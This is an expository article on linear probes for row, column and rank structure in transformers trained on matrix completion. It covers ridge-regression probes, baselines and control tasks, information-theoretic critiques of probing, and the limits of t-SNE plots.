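# Linear Probes for Rank, Row, Column and Group Structure in Transformers During Training

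## Matrices, transformers and linear probes

A neural network turns its input into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and transforms them step by step until it produces an answer. A linear probe is a simple model that a researcher fits to these internal vectors to predict a chosen quantity, such as the tense of a verb, the latitude of a city, or the row of a table that a number sits in. Fitting the probe does not change the network. If the probe's predictions are also accurate on examples that were not used to fit it, the quantity is decodable, which means it can be recovered from a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector.

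Matrices suit this kind of test because the experimenter generates the data and so knows every row, column and rank exactly. Several groups have trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on matrix problems and related problems in algebra, then looked inside them for the structure they put into the data. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, did this with a small BERT, a transformer that fills in blanks, trained to supply the missing cells of 7 by 7 matrices.

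### Low-rank matrices and missing cells

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of its rows that can be scaled and added to produce every row. A 7 by 7 matrix of random numbers almost always has rank 7. In a matrix of rank 2, every row is a weighted sum of the same two rows, and every column is a weighted sum of the same two columns.

There is an equivalent definition that matters more for probing. An n by n matrix X has rank at most r exactly when X = UVᵀ, where U and V have n rows but only r columns each. The cell in row i and column j is then a sum of r products:

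X_ij = U_i1·V_j1 + … + U_ir·V_jr

U and V are the low-rank factors of X. Row i of U holds r numbers that summarize row i of X, and row j of V does the same for column j. The factors are not unique, since doubling U and halving V does not change their product.

In the slides of their talk, Gopalani and colleagues use a 3 by 3 case that is small enough to do by hand:

```
 visible cells          full matrix
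  1    ?    3            1   -2    3
  1   -2    ?            1   -2    3
 -2    4    ?           -2    4   -6
```

The full matrix has rank 1, with U = (1, 1, −2) and V = (1, −2, 3), so its bottom right cell is −2 × 3 = −6. A reader who knows that the rank is 1 can also find this value from the left-hand table alone, because the first column shows that row 3 is −2 times row 1. Rows 1 and 2 have the same first entry, so they are identical, and the missing entry in each can be copied from the other.

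Matrix completion is the task of predicting the missing entries of a low-rank matrix from the visible ones. Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, proved that an efficient algorithm can recover most low-rank matrices exactly from a large enough random sample of their cells. *The Power of Convex Relaxation* (2009) counts 2nr − r² degrees of freedom in an n by n matrix of rank r, and no method can complete the matrix exactly from fewer visible cells than that. For a 7 by 7 matrix of rank 2, the minimum is 28 − 4 = 24 of the 49 cells.

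### Inside a transformer

A transformer takes as input a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. In a language model these are words or pieces of words, and in a matrix model they can be single numbers. For each token, the network looks up a learned vector called the token embedding and adds a learned positional embedding, which depends only on the token's position in the sequence. The sum is the token's starting vector, called its embedding.

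A stack of layers then updates that vector. Each layer, called a "block" in *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), has an attention part and a feedforward part, and each part adds its output to the vector it receives. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. In a 4-layer model, each token therefore has one embedding and four hidden states, and a researcher can fit a probe to any of the five.

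The attention part consists of several attention heads working side by side. A head computes three shorter vectors from each token's current vector: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query of token i with the key of every token j, turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

α_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d_k), output_i = Σ_j α_ij·v_j

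Here d_k is the dimension of the key vectors. A head whose weights fall mostly on cells of the same matrix row carries information along that row. The feedforward part processes each token separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. The embedding of a single cell cannot contain the other numbers in its row, so if a probe finds them in that cell's hidden state, attention brought them there.

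Unlike the models behind chatbots, BERT has attention heads that can use tokens both before and after the current one. It is trained to guess blanked-out words from their surroundings. The original model has 12 layers and about 100 million parameters, and 15% of the tokens in each training text are selected for guessing (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Masked Language Models*).

Training starts from random weights. Each step computes the loss, which is the model's error on a batch of examples, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step, so researchers can use a series of checkpoints to probe the model as it was early, halfway and late in training.

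### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method under that name. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the vectors at each layer of image-recognition networks and measured how well it identified the object in the picture. They blocked gradients from the probes into the network so that training the probes could not change the model. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, probe error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

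Alain and Bengio explain that result by distinguishing the amount of information in a layer from its form. A linear probe measures whether information is present in a form that a linear map can extract, which is also the form the network's last layer needs. Later layers can improve the form even though they can only lose information about the picture, since each layer only transforms the previous layer's output. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a raw dump of the bytes of an image file. The dump holds more information, but only the picture would help someone who has to run.

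Probing during training goes back to the same paper, in which Alain and Bengio probed a second image network, Inception v3, at four points over two weeks of training and found that the probes' errors fell.

For numerical quantities the usual fit today is ridge regression. The researcher freezes the model, runs m examples through it, and stacks the resulting vectors, each of length d, into a matrix H with m rows and d columns. The probe target, the quantity to predict, goes into a matrix Y with one row per example and c columns. If the target is the content of a 7-cell row, c is 7. The probe is a matrix W with d rows and c columns that makes HW as close to Y as possible while keeping its own entries small:

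minimise ‖Y − HW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives (HᵀH + λI)W = HᵀY, where I is the identity matrix, and hence

W = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹HᵀY

The number λ controls the penalty on large weights. This penalty matters because hidden states often have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, which can let a probe fit accidental patterns in a small sample. For any λ above zero, the inverse exists and the solution is unique, so the same data and λ give the same probe.

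Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used this formula to predict the coordinates of places from the hidden states of language models. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, used it to predict categories such as past tense, giving Y one column per category with a 1 in the correct column and 0 elsewhere. Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation, trying a range of values and keeping the one that predicts best on examples left out of the fit. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tried twenty or more values in each case and gave the probe an intercept, a constant added to every prediction.

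A probe in two dimensions shows the whole procedure. Suppose that four examples have the hidden states (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and that their targets are 1, 3, −3 and −1. The averages are all zero, so the probe needs no intercept. Multiplying out gives

HᵀH = 4I and HᵀY = (8, −4)

With λ = 0 the probe is W = (2, −1), which reproduces all four targets. With λ = 1 we divide by 5 instead of 4, so W shrinks to (1.6, −0.8). On two held-out examples, (2, 1) with target 3 and (0, 2) with target −2, the λ = 1 probe predicts 2.4 and −1.6, giving absolute errors of 0.6 and 0.4.

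If the target for the same four hidden states is instead the product of their two coordinates (1, −1, −1, 1), then HᵀY = (0, 0) and the probe is zero for every λ. The linear probe recovers nothing about the target even though the hidden state determines it completely. This could happen with a rank-1 matrix if the two coordinates were a cell's row factor and column factor, because their product would be the cell's entry. A low linear probe score can therefore mean either that the information is absent or that it is stored in another form.

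Four scores are in common use. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between prediction and target, here (0.36 + 0.16)/2 = 0.26. It is hard to interpret without knowing how much the target varies. R² accounts for that variation. It is 1 minus the probe's total squared error divided by the total squared error of always guessing the held-out average. In the worked example the average is 0.5, so R² = 1 − 0.52/12.5, or about 0.96. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. R² can also go well below zero, as with the product target, where it is −1 on the same two held-out examples. Cosine similarity suits targets that are vectors. It compares the directions of the predicted and true vectors, ignores their lengths, and reaches 1 when they point the same way. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is used for categories.

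All of these count only on held-out data. If the target is the content of a row, the row's seven cells share that target. Splitting by cells would put some of them in the fitting set and others in the test set, so the probe could score well by matching test cells to a row in the fitting set. Splitting by whole matrices avoids this.

Even when a probe scores well on held-out data, the model may not use the decoded information, as Gurnee and Tegmark point out in their description of the method.

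### A BERT that completes matrices

To generate each matrix, Gopalani and colleagues fill two 7 by 2 tables, U and V, with random numbers between −1 and 1 and multiply them to get X = UVᵀ, which has rank at most 2. They round the entries to two decimals and mask each cell with probability 0.3. On average 34 cells stay visible, 10 more than the minimum of 24.

The 49 cells become a sequence of 49 tokens, one row after another. The vocabulary has a separate token for every number from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.01, plus one for a missing cell. Nothing in this input marks the end of a row, so the model has to learn from the data that positions 1 and 8 belong to the same column. It also has to learn which numbers are close in value, because at the start of training the token for 0.44 is no closer to the token for 0.45 than to the one for −0.90.

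The model is a BERT with 4 layers and 8 attention heads per layer. It outputs one number for each of the 49 cells, and the loss is the mean squared error over all 49, including the visible ones. About 70% of the terms in the loss are therefore for cells whose values are already in the input, whereas BERT's loss on text covers only the tokens selected for prediction. Training runs for 50,000 steps with 256 new matrices per step, or nearly 13 million matrices. Because no matrix is repeated, the model has no fixed training set to memorise. Its sudden improvement therefore differs from grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early and does well on unseen ones only much later.

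The 2024 BERT is a toy model by 2026 standards. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) presents MatrixFormer, which has about 78 million parameters and fills gaps in film ratings, data tables and economic panels without retraining. MatrixFormer also has the grid structure built in, since its attention runs along rows and then along columns. The 2024 BERT has no built-in grid structure, which makes it interesting to probe.

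Its loss falls quickly at first and then hardly moves for thousands of steps, a period called the loss plateau. Around step 15,000 the loss drops sharply, although the training procedure has not changed, and it ends at about 0.004.

During the plateau, the model copies each visible cell and outputs 0 for each masked one, so in the 3 by 3 example the first row would come out as 1, 0, 3. At step 4,000 the error is 0.00034 on visible cells and 0.2236 on masked cells. The masked error is almost exactly the average squared error of always answering 0, which equals the variance of an entry. Each entry is a sum of two products of independent random numbers, each with variance 1/3, so its variance is 2 × 1/9, or about 0.222.

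Gopalani and colleagues tested the copying by replacing the missing-cell token with the token for 0.44, and the model returned a value close to 0.44 in those cells. It also copied matrices of unrelated random numbers, which have no low-rank structure. Disabling the attention heads at this stage barely changed its output.

During the plateau the total loss barely changed, but the model kept getting better at copying visible cells. Their error fell from about 0.0009 to 0.00003 between steps 1,000 and 14,000, a roughly thirtyfold drop. This hardly affected the total because the masked cells contributed about 0.067 to the loss throughout (0.3 times 0.2236).

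After the drop, the model still copies the visible cells, but it now computes the masked ones. At step 50,000 the error on masked cells is about 0.013, or an R² of roughly 0.94. No model could remove all of the remaining error. Each row of a rank-2 matrix has two factor values, which can't be determined from fewer than two visible cells. The same is true of columns, and with 30% masking, about one matrix in twenty has such a row or column.

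The standard method for comparison is nuclear-norm minimisation. Among the matrices that match the visible cells, it chooses the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. These values measure how strongly a matrix stretches space in each independent direction. On matrices of the same kind, the best of five relaxed versions of this method had an error of about 0.040 on masked cells, three times the BERT's. The BERT's solutions also had a larger nuclear norm, so it is evidently using a different method.

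Small transformers often learn part of a task before a loss plateau ends. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained one on a task where the first output copies the first input and each later output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs modulo 17. The model learned the copy early but stayed stuck on the sums. The share of its attention on the right inputs rose well before the loss fell. This model had one layer and a single head, so the result may not hold for the matrix BERT. But it shows that a network can change internally while its loss is flat, which is the main reason for probing at several checkpoints instead of only at the end.

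In the 2024 study, Gopalani and colleagues fitted their main probes on a 12-layer version of the model to bring out the contrast between layers. These probes found the contents of a cell's row in some of the middle layers. The loss figures above come from the 4-layer version. The two versions behave in broadly similar ways, but the sudden drop in loss comes earlier in deeper models, so step 15,000 does not mark the drop in the 12-layer version.

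## How much of a probe's score comes from the probe

A linear probe with enough input dimensions can fit any labels. Suppose the rows of a matrix H are k examples, each a vector of d numbers, with an extra column of ones for the intercept. If the rows are linearly independent, the equation HW = Y has an exact solution for every possible set of targets Y. Independence requires d to be at least k − 1, and when d is that large, the rows are almost always independent if the vectors are random. For example, if three points on a sheet of paper don't lie on one line, a flat plane passes through any three heights chosen above them.

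The matrix BERT has 49 positional embeddings, one for each cell of its 7 by 7 input. Suppose each has 64 coordinates and we fit a probe to predict a position's column. Since 64 is more than 48, the probe predicts the right column for all 49 positions, even if the model is untrained and its embeddings are random. A probe could identify the prime-numbered positions equally well.

### Choosing what to leave out

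Testing on held-out data detects this kind of fit only if the test vectors are new to the probe. Splitting the data by matrix was enough when probing for the contents of a row. It doesn't work when probing for the column of a position, because every matrix uses the same 49 positional embeddings, so a test set of new matrices contains only vectors the probe has already fitted.

The researcher has to test the probe on positions left out of the fitting, for example by fitting it on six rows of the grid, predicting the columns of the seven positions in the remaining row, and repeating this for each row. If the embeddings are random, the left-out vectors are unrelated to the others, so the probe does no better than chance, which is 1 in 7, or 7 of the 49 positions on average. If we treat the guesses as independent, chance would give 12 or more correct answers about 4% of the time, so a score of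 25% from one model would be weak evidence of column structure. If training has made each embedding roughly the sum of a row vector and a column vector, what the probe learned from six rows carries over to the seventh.

Token embeddings have the same problem. The entries of these matrices lie between −2 and 2, so only 401 of the number tokens occur. In a model with 400 or more coordinates per token, a probe could recover every visible cell's value exactly from random token embeddings. Testing on new matrices would not reveal this, because they use the same tokens. A fair test would leave some of the numbers out of the probe's training data.

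Probes on language models often work in this regime. In *RAPTOR* (2026), a linear classifier separated the fitting examples perfectly in 152 of 168 cases, which covered 28 layers on each of six datasets. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, fitted ridge classifiers to 48 prompts, half of them on topics that are politically sensitive in China, using hidden states with 4,096 coordinates in one of the models. Accuracy on the fitting prompts was 100% at every layer tested. It was also 100% for telling food from technology, and for randomly shuffled labels from the third layer up. Under cross-validation, accuracy on the shuffled labels fell to about 50%, which is chance, while accuracy on the real labels was between 73% and 100% across eight models.

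Too little fitting data can also lower a probe's score. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a probe on hidden states with 5,376 coordinates scored 0.394 on a control quantity when fitted on about 218 scenarios, 0.621 on about 421, and 0.752 on about 852. The model was the same each time, so the increase came from the additional fitting data.

### Untrained models, shuffled targets and the raw input

A high probe score on held-out data can show that the vectors contain the information, but not that training put it there. A network with random weights scrambles its input without destroying it, and a probe can often undo enough of the scrambling to recover the information. The obvious comparison is to fit the same probe to the same architecture with random weights.

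*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared probes on a trained BERT with probes on 100 copies of the network with random weights. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative beat guessing by a wide margin on every layer of the trained network, but none did significantly better than the probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

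The same work repeats Gurnee and Tegmark's probe for place coordinates on a small language model. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Adding random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained model ended clearly ahead of the random ones, but much of its location information was already in the word embeddings.

To turn this comparison into a test, the researcher fits probes to B random models and computes

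p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random models, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a test this small can reach the usual 5% threshold. For a four-layer BERT, 20 random copies take almost no compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends partially trained checkpoints as a baseline. For the matrix BERT, a checkpoint from the plateau, when the model only copies, would work well.

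How well a probe does on a randomly initialised model depends on its target. In *SAEBench* (2025), linear probes typically scored substantially lower on randomly initialised models than on trained ones. Nothing makes untrained attention favour cells in the same row, so a probe for the contents of a cell's row should recover only that cell's own value from an untrained BERT, though a probe for the cell's position should succeed.

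Shuffling the targets keeps the trained model but breaks the link between each hidden state and its label. The choice of unit matters as much here as it does when splitting the data. *Refit the Probe* (2026) covers networks trained on several sequence tasks, including one built on S₃, the group of the six ways to reorder three objects. Its control swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs, which preserves the relationships among labels within a sequence. The control probes scored between 0.175 and 0.179, close to the 0.177 expected from guessing based only on position in the sequence. The real probe on the transformer scored 0.938. Saha and colleagues used shuffled factors in the same way on MatrixFormer, and studies of regression use a related control in which the weights to be decoded never change.

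*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a control that reduces each hidden state to 64 random combinations of its coordinates. The paper notes that these combinations still carry part of the original information, so the control does not give a chance baseline.

A researcher can also keep the probe and the hidden states the same and change the target to something that should be equally easy to read. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) compared small language models that encode position differently. They fitted probes on 1,000 prompts to predict an item's position in a list of 20, then tested them on 1,000 others. Accuracy was 94.8% in a model that encodes position in every layer and 82.7% in one that does so only in layers with a short attention window. Probes for the object paired with each item scored 99.0% and 99.4% in the same two models. The second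 model's hidden states are thus no harder to read in general, and the loss is specific to position.

For matrix completion, the most important baseline is a probe on the raw input. Suppose the target is the complete row, including its missing cells. A linear probe on the 49 input numbers, with 0 in place of each missing one, predicts the visible 70% of cells perfectly. Its best prediction for each missing cell is 0, because cells have no linear correlation with one another across random low-rank matrices. Its R² is therefore 0.70, and the cosine similarity between its predicted rows and the true ones is roughly 0.8. If a probe on one cell's hidden state also reaches an R² of 0.70, attention has gathered the visible part of the row in one place, but only a higher score would show that the model has computed anything about the missing part.

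*Conditional probing* (2021) proposes a general form of this comparison. The researcher fits one probe to the baseline and hidden state combined, fits another to the baseline alone, and reports the difference in their scores. When the target is the difference between two sets of texts, *Excess Separability* (2026) requires a stricter baseline, the strongest classifier one can build from the texts' surface features.

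### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. Their main example was predicting each word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, using the hidden states of ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT. For the control task, they gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags, and used that tag everywhere the word appeared.

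A probe can predict control labels in new sentences if it recognises the word and has memorised its tag, whereas it can predict labels shuffled example by example no better than chance on held-out data. The control score therefore measures memorisation that carries over to held-out data. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

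| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes score almost the same on the real task. The large nonlinear probe memorises nearly everything on the control task, so its 97.3% on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the probes barely reduced their accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a common way to restrain a network by switching off random units during training, did not reliably help.

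Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network placed over the same word embeddings, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes on the untrained network rely more on recognising the word.

In the column example, the 49 positions take the place of words, so the control task gives each position a random column label. If a researcher splits the data by matrices, the probe with 64 coordinates scores 100% on both the real and the random labels, so its selectivity is zero. Selectivity would also be zero for a trained model with perfect column structure. The control task therefore shows that this split is useless here, and a useful test has to leave out positions.

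Several studies from 2026 rely on controls of this kind. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), nonlinear probes seemed to recover an object's colour from all six language models tested, with the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time. The control probes did as well or better, and a high top-ten score is easy to get when there are only about eight colours to choose from.

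*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state copied from a model's written reasoning leads to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could score well by recognising how early a state is. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so a score of 0.5 is guessing.

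The term "control task" has come to be used more loosely over time. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task as random labels for inputs, without the rule that a repeated word keeps its label, which amounts to shuffling the labels.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) also criticizes the original control-task design. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, reached 74.48% on a control task. Selectivity would rank it as the worst probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a hidden state can encode which word it belongs to, in which case a probe's success on a random mapping from words to tags comes partly from the representation.

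### Counting the effort

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one has found a simple rule and the other has memorised thousands of cases. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that separates them. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total must also account for the bits needed to describe it.

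In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. With K possible labels, the first t₁ labels cost log₂ K bits each. Both of them then fit the same probe to the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block, and so on:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1)

Here p_i is the probe fitted to the first i blocks. If a probe learns the pattern from few examples, the later blocks take few bits to send. In the variational version, Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, and the bits needed for their precision count toward the total code length.

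The online code always scores the probe on labels it has not yet seen, so a perfect fit to the 49 points does not shorten the code. Without a probe, each column label takes log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, and all 49 take about 138 bits. If the embeddings have clear column structure and the probe can learn it from two rows, the first 14 labels take about 39 bits and the remaining 35 take almost none. With random embeddings, what the probe learns from earlier positions doesn't help it predict later ones, so the total stays at 138 bits or more.

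Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's task. On ELMo's embedding layer, a nonlinear probe had an accuracy of 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the control tags, which made the random labels look easier to decode than the real ones. Code length gave the expected order, with 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the control tags using the variational code, and 173 and 302 using the online code. For this layer, accuracy gave the wrong order in eight of ten probe settings, while code length never did.

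Code length also separated trained from random networks more clearly than accuracy did. In a second set of experiments, part-of-speech probes on ELMo's first layer reached 97.8% accuracy with the trained network and 95.7% with random weights. The online code was 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 for the random one, about 50% longer. A code length still has to be compared with something, so it improves the random-model and control-task baselines but doesn't replace them.

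### The hidden state holds no more than the input

A more basic objection is that looking for information in hidden states makes little sense in the first place. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define probing as estimating mutual information, which is the number of bits by which knowing a representation R reduces uncertainty about a target T:

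I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the target T before seeing the representation R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on an input S can increase its information about T. BERT almost never maps two different sentences to the same vectors, so it loses no information either, and I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S). The same applies to the matrix BERT, whose 49 tokens already contain all the information that any hidden state could have about the rows, the factors or the rank.

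Pimentel and colleagues disagree with Hewitt and Liang and recommend using the most powerful probe available. Any probe's average loss in bits per label is at least H(T | R), so every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest bound. They also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. The ideal solver of a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters.

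Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of the sentence. In theory, BERT's vectors hold at least as much information about parts of speech as fixed word vectors do. Yet the estimates favoured BERT in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish BERT's measured gain was −4.2%. The researchers attributed this to imperfect probes fitted on limited data, and concluded that the field should define how easily a probe can extract information, which mutual information does not measure.

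The gap between the ideal and the actual probe is what a linear probe measures. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) summarises it, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) split a probe's cost per label into the uncertainty of the labels, the mutual information, and the probe's own error:

cost = H(T) − I(T; R) + error

H(T) and I(T; R) do not change between two layers that both preserve the input. If a linear probe does better on the later layer, the whole difference comes from the error term. That difference reflects what Alain and Bengio called the form of the information, which is what someone probing for row structure wants to know about. However, a different family of probes could rank the layers differently.

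*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines information relative to a limited set of predictors. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the plan it describes, but it is useless to a reader who cannot break the code. Decrypting it creates usable information, so the data-processing inequality does not hold for this definition. With suitable restrictions on the predictors, the definition reduces to R².

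A linear probe recovers none of the product target in the earlier four-point example, just as it recovers none of the encrypted message. If the next layer computes the product and stores it as a third coordinate, the probe's R² rises to 1, even though the mutual information between the activations and the product is one bit at both layers.

A more powerful probe gives a tighter bound only if there is enough data to fit it, which is another reason to keep probes simple. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compares linear and nonlinear probes for social bias in 72 settings with 300 examples each. The linear probe's median advantage in AUROC was 0.068 over a kernel classifier and 0.015 over a small neural network.

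### A probe on a matrix memory

In *Constant-Memory Recall*, Larson (2026) trained a small network that stores what it reads in two 64 by 64 matrices. Each input sequence contains 32 new pairings of tokens. Given one token, the network chose its partner correctly from the 32 candidates 99.95% of the time. Larson then fitted ridge probes to predict the correct partner's vector, using 24,576 fresh examples for fitting and 4,096 queries for testing. On the last hidden state before the output, the mean cosine similarity between predicted and true vectors was 0.894. A probe fitted to shuffled data reached 0.094.

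Larson chose the strength of the ridge penalty on the same 4,096 queries that produced the score, and therefore calls the results descriptive only. The reported score is the best of several attempts on the test data, so it is biased upwards. With one number to tune and thousands of queries, the bias is probably small, and it could not plausibly produce a gap of 0.8. It matters more for the other probes in the study. Probes on quantities read directly from the memory matrices scored between 0.118 and 0.167, against 0.104 to 0.112 for their shuffled versions. A bias of a few hundredths could account for much of that difference. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation within the fitting examples would have avoided the problem.

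The high score also comes from one separate checkpoint of one training run. In the three main runs, the share of predictions with a cosine above 0.9 varied from 0.686 to 0.951. Because the training loss included a term that rewarded a high cosine with the target vector, it is no surprise that a linear map finds that vector just before the output. The probe confirms that training achieved this objective, which is a weaker result than finding a structure that the loss did not reward.

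Low scores are just as easy to misread. When Larson set the first memory matrix to zero, the network's accuracy fell to 3.4% or less in all three runs, so the network depends on what that matrix stores. Yet the probe on the matrix's readout scored 0.118, barely above its shuffled control at 0.112. The information was there in some form, but this probe could not extract it.

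## Row and column structure in embeddings and hidden states

A probe of a matrix model can target a cell's index, the contents of its row, or, if the cell is missing from the input, its true value. In the 3 by 3 example, the bottom right cell is missing. Its index is row 3, column 3, its row is (−2, 4, 0) with 0 standing in for the missing cell, and its true value is −6.

A high probe score means something different for each of these targets because they require different amounts of computation. The index depends only on the token's position in the sequence, so the embedding contains it before any layer has run. The row contents are in other tokens, so attention has to move them to the probed token. The value of a missing cell is not in the input, so the model has to compute it.

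### Values and positions in the trained embeddings

Gopalani and colleagues examined the embeddings of the trained 4-layer BERT without probes. For the token embeddings they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. One of the top two directions separates positive from negative numbers, and along the other the tokens shift gradually as the absolute value grows. The length of the embedding vector also depends on absolute value, and between −1.5 and 1.5 a number and its negative have embeddings of about the same length.

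PCA does not use the numbers that the tokens stand for, so the ordering is better evidence than a probe fitted to all the tokens. With enough coordinates, such a probe could recover the values even from random embeddings, whereas PCA would not put random embeddings in numerical order.

A number is the product of its sign and its size, so a linear probe cannot fully recover it from the two PCA directions. If one coordinate held only the sign and the other only the size, and the numbers were spread evenly around zero, the best linear probe on those two coordinates would reach an R² of 0.75. The remaining information has to come from the other directions of the embedding or from the model's nonlinear layers. The model already has to learn each token's numerical value to copy visible cells, and the ordering appears before the loss drops.

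Gopalani and colleagues plotted the 49 positional embeddings with t-SNE, a method for mapping vectors to two dimensions that is designed to keep similar ones close together. Positions in the same column tend to cluster, although no token marks the end of a row. The model has therefore learned from the data that columns repeat every seven positions.

The model's errors on unfamiliar matrices are consistent with this. When Gopalani and colleagues changed the rank or the number of rows, the trained model performed about as well as nuclear-norm minimisation. It did worse when they changed the number of columns, which puts most positions in a different column from the one they had in training.

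### Limits of a t-SNE plot

t-SNE turns the distances between vectors into probabilities that two vectors are neighbours. It then arranges points on the page so that the same kind of calculation, applied to the page, gives probabilities as close as possible to the original ones. Mathematicians have proved that well-separated round clusters in the data show up as clusters in the plot.

The reverse inference, from a clustered plot to clustered data, is much weaker. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) showed that a perfectly clustered plot can come from data with almost no separation between the clusters, because adding the same constant to every squared distance does not change t-SNE's output.

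Suppose positions in the same column are 1 apart and positions in different columns are 3 apart. The silhouette score, a standard measure of clustering, is a point's average distance to the nearest other cluster minus its average distance to the rest of its own cluster, divided by the larger of the two. Here it is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67, where 1 is perfect separation. If we add 100 to every squared distance, the distances become √101 ≈ 10.05 and √109 ≈ 10.44. The silhouette score falls to 0.04, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same plot.

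This could easily happen with positional embeddings. Adding a constant C to every squared distance is equivalent to giving each vector its own extra component of length √(C/2), orthogonal to everything else. Whatever remains of the random initial weights in each embedding would act as such a component. We can't tell from the plot whether the column makes up most of a positional embedding or only a small part of it.

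The plot supports the claim that positions in the same column tend to be closer to one another than to other positions. t-SNE receives no column labels, so noise alone would be unlikely to group the 49 points by column. Measuring the strength of the column component would require a column probe tested on held-out positions, because a probe fitted to all 49 positions succeeds on random vectors too.

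Bergam and colleagues also proved that t-SNE can't depict an extreme outlier, however far it lies from the other data. A positional embedding unlike all the others could therefore look like an ordinary member of a cluster in a t-SNE plot.

### Heads that attend along rows and columns

After the drop in loss, many of the BERT's attention heads reflect the grid's structure. An attention map for this model is a 49 by 49 table of the weights each cell gives to every cell, including itself. In layer 2, head 1 mostly attends to cells in the same row, which shows up as seven square blocks along the table's diagonal, and head 2 attends to cells in the same column, which produces parallel lines seven steps apart. In layer 4, head 3 attends to the cell itself.

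The row head shows that the model has learned rows as well as columns. A head computes its attention weights from the tokens' current vectors, so it can give more weight to cells in the same row as the current token only if those vectors encode the row. The vectors must therefore encode the row index by the time layer 2 runs, even though the t-SNE plot groups positions by column.

Rows and columns are the right places to look for a missing entry. In a rank-1 matrix, any missing entry follows from three visible ones, as long as the one in the denominator isn't zero:

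X_ij = X_ik · X_lj / X_lk

X_ik is in the same row as the missing cell, X_lj is in the same column, and X_lk is where row l and column k cross. For the bottom right cell of the 3 by 3 example, this gives −2 × 3 / 1 = −6. A row head can fetch the −2 and a column head can fetch the 3. The 1 is in neither the row nor the column of the missing cell, so fetching it takes two steps. For example, a row head could move it to the cell that holds the 3, and a column head in a later layer could bring both down. For rank 2, the formula comes from setting the determinant of a 3 by 3 block to zero, and it uses eight visible entries. Gopalani and colleagues did not establish which procedure their model follows.

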